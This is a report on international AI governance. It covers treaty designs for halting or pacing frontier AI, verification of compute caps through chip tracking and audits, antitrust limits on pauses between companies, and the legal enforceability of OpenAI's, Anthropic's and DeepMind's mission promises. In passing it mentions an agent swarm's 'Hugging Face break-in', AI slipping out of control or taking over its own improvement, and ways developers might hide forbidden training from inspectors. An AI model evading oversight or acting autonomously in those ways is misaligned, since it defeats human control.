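The MIRI cap is low enough that nobody could lawfully train another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, though people could go on using the original. The draft also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues want it to cover every country. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

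An inspectorate could let development continue under supervision. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect, audit and test any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The IAEA itself cannot punish anyone. Its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions fifteen months later. A developer can release several new models in that time. The United States and China could also veto sanctions against themselves, so an AI agency that relied on the Security Council would be weakest against the two countries that matter most.

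The model for a joint laboratory is CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. CERN's members share its costs and publish its results, but they have never stopped others from building an accelerator. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further and proposes a secure international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI.

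Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* raises a serious objection to any such place. It argues that no existing institution could house AGI without inviting attack, because an AI out of control would threaten everyone and one under control would threaten its controllers' rivals. Joint ownership would partly answer this, since each member would have its own staff inside the building, but it would not reassure a nuclear-armed country that was not a member.

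| Design | Duty | Trigger | Inspector | Penalty | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Do not build or use AI that does certain things | A forbidden use, behaviour or capability | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Halt, as drafted by Scher and colleagues | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and no research toward superintelligence | Size of a training run, or purpose of the research | A technical body under a US–China council, plus each country's own agencies | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project | No access to advanced chips, and pressure to join |
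| Inspectorate on the nuclear model | Admit inspectors and meet safety standards | Capability or compute above a set level | An international agency | A report to the Security Council | Suppliers refuse to sell them sensitive equipment |
| Joint laboratory as a monopoly | Stop advanced work everywhere else | Advanced training outside the laboratory | Member states | Members would have to agree on one | Members would have to persuade them to stop, or deny them chips |

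The red-line proposals leave the most cells unsettled, which probably helps explain why so many people have signed them.

### How could members check?

A cap is the easiest term to verify, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described how rival states might check each other's compliance using security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people with inside knowledge. Engineers had yet to build or properly test some of the equipment.

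#### Finding the data centres

Members would begin by declaring their large data centres, with the location, power supply and number of chips at each. Others could compare the list with satellite images, building permits and electricity use. Analysts already estimate the size of the biggest AI sites this way, so this step needs little new technology.

Finding what a government left off its list is harder. Before 1991 the IAEA inspected the sites that Iraq had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for undeclared chips from the start, using suppliers' records, power consumption and tips from insiders.

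#### Tracking the chips

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory because few companies make them. Older chips are harder to track because owners have resold, rented out and smuggled them. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum in low-precision arithmetic, sixteen would take a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

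The time a chip takes to respond can also help show where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. Nvidia built optional software on this principle in 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check where advanced chips are after export. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports. Location checks cannot reveal what a chip is doing, and an owner can disconnect a chip that doesn't otherwise need to be online.

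#### Working out what a cluster ran

Inspectors would need to find out whether a cluster was training a new model or only running an old one, ideally without seeing the developer's secrets. This is the least developed step in checking compliance.

Yonadav Shavit suggested one method in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they held. The developer would later hand over the training data, code and saved weights, and inspectors would rerun short pieces of the training to see whether one set of weights led to the next. They could check a random sample of these pieces. If a developer hid forbidden work in 1% of the pieces, the chance of catching at least one in *n* checks would be 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300.

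Those figures are encouraging, but they depend on complete records and on inspectors recognising forbidden work. Reinforcement learning makes such work harder to recognise. In this later stage of training, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so much of the computation resembles ordinary use. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access until it exists.

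#### Inspectors and insiders

Some voluntary outside inspection has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The evaluators had seen the evidence and were free to disclose that their findings depended on it. A Chinese official reading an American inspector's redacted report would have to take much more on trust than the evaluators did.

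Treaties can also provide for inspections at short notice, known as challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request one almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish or hostile, and it may have to reveal the source of its suspicion. Frequent random inspections might work better for an AI treaty, because no government would have to accuse another.

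Whistleblowers matter most for rules about research, since electricity use may not reveal a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing researchers. A treaty could offer informants protection abroad, but this would do little for those who cannot leave their country. Whistleblower channels and interviews exist today, but nobody has shown that they would reliably expose a secret state programme.

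### How long would a compute cap last?

Even perfect inspection would not keep a fixed cap on training compute effective for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, separates this effect from that of bigger training runs by combining a trend in models' capabilities with data on the compute used to train them.

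A capability that requires 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would require 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The last column below shows how many H100s could do the training in 90 days, at the speed assumed earlier.

| When | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10<sup>26</sup> | about 13,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 2,100 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about 360 |
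| After three years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 60 |

With cooling, 13,000 of these chips draw about 18 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 360 chips needed after two years draw about half a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. The training compute needed for the capability would fall below the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold after about fifteen months, and below MIRI's cap after a little more than two and a half years.

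The table's starting point may already be too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported a December statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. If a frontier model now takes half of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, everything in the table happens nearly five months sooner.

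Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong, a pseudonymous commenter called the disclosure bad news for treaties that depend on verifying compute. If large clusters are no longer necessary, watching them is not enough. Another user replied that the statement covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more compute. Both points are reasonable, but the second helps inspectors only temporarily.

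The sixfold figure may not hold under a strict cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers allowed to train only small models would gain less from such techniques and have fewer chances to discover new ones.

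Still, to hold capability constant, a treaty would need to either lower its cap about sixfold a year or slow the research. The MIRI draft allows changes to its thresholds and also restricts research, which is more coherent than a fixed cap alone. But restricting research makes the treaty depend on checking what scientists think about and tell each other, which inspectors are least equipped to do.

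### What else could a rule measure?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in November. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

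Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's loss figures and a list of drawbacks. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. A limit on loss might therefore push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies could also change their measured loss by adjusting the training mix. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results directly.

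A rule could instead depend on tests of what models can do, as the red lines would require. This is closer to what governments care about, but it is hard to keep the tests adequate as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company might also submit a deliberately weakened model for testing to stay below a threshold.

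Other proposals measure the development process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. Counting all of the company's work toward the limit would be simplest, but it would discourage safety research, so they exclude some safety and product work. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless activity than miss a dangerous one.

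A company could escape a cap on single runs by splitting its work into many small experiments, but this would not get it around a limit on annual research compute. Satellites could not enforce an annual limit, which would need an auditor with detailed access to the company's records. The most practical rule would probably use a low compute threshold to decide which developers outsiders must examine, then base any restrictions on tests and records. McCandlish likewise wants rules to consider capability and the speed of research as well as the size of a run.

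### Can companies slow down without a treaty?

A handful of companies could in principle agree on a pause faster than governments could ratify one. In July 2026, employees of several leading laboratories signed a letter asking for government support. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools, built with international coordination, that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

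Amodei took up the idea on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. The essay proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes have.
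- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Companies signed the White House accord later that month, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. This falls well short of a limit on progress.

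Amodei's "pacing" is much milder than MIRI's halt: it leaves time for safety work while training continues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The November essay calls for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also supports keeping chip export controls, which may make the agreement with China harder to get.

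#### The antitrust problem

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to the complaint, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

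A court would have to decide whether matching public statements amount to an agreement. An explicit pact would be riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), written before the lawsuit, explains that American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but treat a deal between rivals to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. A joint pause closely resembles such a deal. Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public.

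Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses after its model fails a safety test. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that others will stop too. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors. The features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and consequences for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

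A law would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. This is a good reason to prefer a treaty over a private arrangement, since the United States would carry out a treaty through its own laws. In the meantime, clearer antitrust guidance could help with smaller steps, such as sharing incident reports.

Antitrust law is also a useful safeguard because a slowdown designed by the leading company might well preserve its lead, however sincere its chief executive is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a rule that a legislature wrote and a regulator enforced against Anthropic as well as its competitors.

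### Would a treaty entrench the leaders?

The same suspicion applies to states. A cap would leave American and Chinese companies with the best existing models and forbid a latecomer in India or Brazil from training a rival. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable precedent. It recognised five nuclear-armed states, and the other members agreed not to acquire the weapons. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament but still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

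Supporters of a halt can reply that it would restrict the leaders most, because they would otherwise train the largest models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their treaty. Without an agreement, the gap between the leaders and everyone else might also keep growing. This reply is fairly convincing for a halt but much less so for pacing, which lets the leading companies keep improving their models. Latecomers would have a stronger reason to join if membership brought access to AI and a share of its benefits.

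Another objection is that the enforcers could abuse their power. An authority that knew where every large cluster was, and could decide who might train a model or publish an algorithm, would help a government suppress rivals or critics. A joint laboratory with a monopoly would concentrate power even more, because whoever controlled it would also control the most capable AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, but think the present course creates more, given what a single company or state could do with superintelligent AI.

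Whether intrusive inspections are justified depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is without a treaty. Someone who expects it within a few years may see an inspectorate as the smaller danger, while someone who doubts it will see a treaty that is sure to concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. The treaty's terms can reduce this disagreement somewhat, for example by limiting inspectors to large computing clusters, letting researchers appeal against decisions, and making the powers expire unless members renew them.

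Under the MIRI draft, the council would at first include only the United States and China, though other powerful states might join later. Two rivals are less likely to abuse their powers together than one government alone, but the rest of the world would have little protection if the two agreed to do so. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace-research organisation, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's coalition of democracies. It wants a UN process on verification and a certifying body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. More members would give such a body a better claim to restrict everyone's AI, but would probably also slow its decisions, which could be a problem if a compute cap needed changing several times a year.

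## What have AI companies promised humanity, and who can enforce it?

No treaty on frontier AI is in force, so the companies' own promises are the closest thing most people have to a commitment about who will benefit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they are working to benefit humanity. They use similar wording but have different legal forms, which determine whether anyone can sue them for breaking their promises.

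### How OpenAI rewrote its mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and American charities must describe their mission in a public tax return each year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, can use that description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) tracked each change to the description in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

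In its first tax return, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a profit. It also said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, to see AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and to share its plans and capabilities openly.

| Tax return for | What OpenAI changed | What outsiders lost the means to check |
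|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing openly | Whether it published its plans and research |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" | Little, though the words had made it harder to count a gain for a few people as a gain for humanity |
| 2021 | Replaced "most likely to benefit" with "benefits", and planned to build safe AI itself instead of helping the world to do so | Whether it had picked the best available route, and how much it helped others |
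| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Nothing, as this edit made the promise stricter |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole text with one sentence: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Whether the benefits were spread evenly, whether investors' returns constrained the work, and whether the AI was safe |

The clause on distribution was probably the greatest loss. "As possible" left OpenAI plenty of room for excuses, but a researcher could at least have measured whether the gap between rich and poor users was growing or shrinking. The sentence about "all of humanity" gives no date and names no benefit, so nobody could show that OpenAI had failed, although the phrase sounds stricter because leaving out a single person would make the claim false.

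Most of the criticism has been about safety. Ebrahim reads the loss of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safe products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). The missing word is weak evidence for this because it appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although every return before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form. OpenAI had also used the single sentence before, in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles.

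*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". That explains the new sentence better than it explains the deletions, because OpenAI could have adopted the sentence and kept the clause on distribution.

### What the three companies promise now

OpenAI's Charter says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first, as a trustee does for a child who has inherited money. The Charter also includes what the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, calls an "assist clause". If a careful project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. This promise is much more specific than the mission, although OpenAI would itself judge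 whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company, gives the company's purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". According to its website, Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Neither statement specifies how evenly people should share the benefits. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider that company's stated purpose, while Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company whose directors have no such duty.

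### Who can go to court?

| Legal form | Example | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | Its directors and state attorneys general, with the IRS able to withdraw its tax exemption |
| Public benefit corporation in Delaware | OpenAI Group, Anthropic | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Trust with power over a company's board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by replacing directors |
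| Ordinary company | Alphabet | Nobody, unless a statement misled investors or customers |

The directors of a nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose. If they don't, the state attorney general can sue them on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states have had a say in its affairs.

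A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit to humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

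In a private company worth $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's value early this year, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so a shareholder there now needs only $2 million in shares. That shareholder's case would still be hard to win, because Delaware protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Ebrahim points out that directors also decide how to weigh the interests and what to report about them.

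According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Nevada's attorney general, unlike Delaware's, can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada but later gave up that status.

### Why "humanity" cannot sue

Humanity is not a legal person, so it can't be a plaintiff. An individual could try to sue, but in an American federal court they would have to show that the company caused them a concrete injury that the court could remedy. A farmer in Kenya who has gained nothing from ChatGPT is in the same position as billions of other people and has no contract that promises anything more. It is also unclear what a judge could order OpenAI to give the farmer.

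Charity law has long had the attorney general act for the people a charity serves, because they are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. This works reasonably well for a hospital in Oakland, but it is an odd fit when the beneficiaries are eight billion people, almost none of whom can vote for the attorney general of California. The law on public benefit corporations is stranger because it leaves enforcement to shareholders, whose interests the mission is supposed to balance.

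People can sue over particular harms. Several plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of wrongful death or assisted suicide because of its products' responses to users. Those claims don't depend on any promise OpenAI made about humanity.

#### Musk's lawsuit

Musk came closest to getting a court to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise. He helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years, and sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity into a business. A win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had donated without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

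After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

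Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors got no further than the first question on the verdict form, so OpenAI won without a ruling on whether it had been faithful to its mission. Few people could bring a similar case. Musk was a founder and major donor who could pay for years of litigation, and he also owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost.

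### What California obtained from OpenAI

The attorneys general had more success than Musk. OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and had capped investors' profits. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional structure. That December, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. AI researchers, lawyers and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general to stop the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

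OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the foundation more power than its shareholding would:

- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company.
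- Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission.
- The foundation had a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board.

Ebrahim confuses ownership with control in writing that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. A shareholder with 26% of the profits still controls a company if it has the right to choose the whole board.

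Ebrahim's other objection is much stronger. The foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but their boards have almost the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, counts nine of the foundation's eleven directors who also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics also object that Altman, who sits on both boards, has more than $2 billion invested in companies that do business with OpenAI.

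Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), considers the memorandum's protections stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the potential for profit, and notes that outsiders see little of how these directors make decisions.

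OpenAI's history is another reason for doubt. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had full legal authority over the company and used it to dismiss Altman. Staff threatened to leave and investors applied pressure. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. An independent review found that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern. A future safety committee that blocked a profitable model could face the same pressure, whatever powers the memorandum gives it.

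### The foundation's $167 billion

The foundation's stake could also pay for benefits that the company doesn't provide. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax return. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. That makes it the largest American charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

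The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 2.5 cents for every $100 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation began the year with only about $14 million and completed the restructuring in late October. Giving has since grown quickly. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars of it.

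Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the stake. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their assets a year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be more than $8 billion, but it does not legally count as a private foundation. Its wealth is also in shares of a company that isn't on a stock exchange, so the foundation cannot easily turn much of that wealth into cash.

The OpenAI Foundation says its initial programmes will work on curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI, and helping civil society use it. A cure could eventually reach far more people than a cash payment would, since the foundation's whole stake in OpenAI is worth about $20 per person alive. But nobody outside the foundation has a right to any of the money. The foundation can give away more when OpenAI's shares rise, so directors who want to do good with grants have a reason to favour the company's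 growth even when the safety committee is uneasy about it.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to separate the people who guard its mission from the people who profit from the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. If the trustees thought Anthropic was neglecting humanity's interests, they could replace a majority of the board, and the new majority could dismiss the chief executive.

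The founders have almost as much power. Through a special share, Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

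From the start, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls this a failsafe that protects stockholders. The required majority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the 2023 terms also let the company and large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement, but not members of the public.

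Some override is reasonable, because five trustees with no one above them could also make terrible decisions. However, according to a paper summarised by Governance Intelligence, an investor override makes mission-minded directors less effective because they know investors can bypass them. Control by the founders reduces the danger from outside investors, but it also makes Anthropic's promise depend heavily on seven people who own a great deal of its stock.

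### Does financial interest always win?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examined whether any of these structures changes what companies do. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They are useful to compare because they promise similar things under different legal forms. If the forms worked, the companies with stronger ones should behave noticeably better.

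Lévesque finds that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", mainly because frontier AI needs so much capital. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI has changed its legal form twice since 2019 as it raised money. Lévesque's earlier summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), adds that selling shares to the public will weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but will also let activists buy shares, propose resolutions and use securities law against companies that mislead investors.

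*Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) similarly argues that companies that combine profit incentives with nonprofit oversight, as OpenAI did under its old structure, are structurally incoherent.

Three companies are enough to show that an unusual legal form doesn't guarantee good conduct, but not that legal form makes no difference, and "any tensions" overstates the case. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal was expensive, but Anthropic's executives made it, and the trust played no visible part.

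OpenAI's restructuring is better evidence that a company's legal form matters. The attorneys general could demand concessions only because OpenAI had started as a charity. If Alphabet deleted Google DeepMind's mission, no official would have similar grounds to object.

#### What the companies say

OpenAI's main defence is that it cannot benefit anyone without capital, and its leaders said the restructuring was necessary to attract more investment. In a May 2025 letter quoted by Lawfare, Altman admitted that OpenAI had only a vague idea in 2015 of how to carry out its mission. The founders had not expected to need the hundreds of billions of dollars that Altman now thinks it will take to make OpenAI's services available to everyone.

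This defence is largely right about costs, since no charity has ever raised that much in donations. It explains why OpenAI wanted investors and dropped the words about financial return, but not why the benefits no longer had to be "widely and evenly distributed". It isn't obvious that investors would have forbidden that requirement.

OpenAI also points to the free version of ChatGPT, which most of its users rely on. Free access benefits many people who could never afford a subscription. But OpenAI can restrict or withdraw the free version at any time, and users would have no claim under the mission if it did.

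Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues instead that directors need to answer to people with no money at stake when a decision could affect the world far beyond the company. Google can point to the work of Google DeepMind, which has given scientists free access to predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, although nobody could have forced it to. A company can evidently do a lot of good without an enforceable mission, but people outside the company cannot count on it to continue.

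The memorandum's least ambitious term suggests that a more enforceable promise is possible. California asked OpenAI to add one independent director within a year, and OpenAI did so in time. Regulators have asked for much more in the past. Ebrahim recalls that when the Californian health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation. An attorney general could have asked OpenAI to offer a model of a certain quality for free in a certain number of countries, or asked its foundation to spend a fixed share of its assets each year. Either term would cover much less than "all of humanity", but someone could check whether it had been met and go to court if it hadn't.

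## Who counts as "all of humanity", and what counts as a benefit?

Nobody can check whether AI has benefited all of humanity without first deciding what the phrase means. It has at least three plausible readings:

- Every person gains something.
- Humanity's gains add up to more than its losses.
- The human species survives and prospers.

A company could keep its promise on one of these readings and break it on another.

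### Two small worlds

If AI made one person in a world of ten better off by 100 and each of the others worse off by 1, the total would rise by 91, but nine of the ten people would lose. The winner could pay each of the others 2, which would leave each of them better off by 1 and the winner better off by 82. Some economists count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, whether or not they do. The losers might reasonably object to that standard if they are never paid.

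Suppose one person's wealth goes from 100 to 200 and another's from 10 to 11. Both gain, so the promise holds even if it covers every single person, but the richer person now has about 18 times as much as the poorer one, up from 10 times. That can hurt the poorer person if the two compete for the same house or hire lawyers against each other, because having 11 against 200 is worse than having 10 against 100.

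We can't tell from either example whether humanity will survive. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, accept that humanity shares the aim of surviving, but point out that this aim only rules out some outcomes and doesn't help with trade-offs. A company could keep a promise that humanity will survive while making most living people poorer, or it could make everyone richer for twenty years and then cause a catastrophe.

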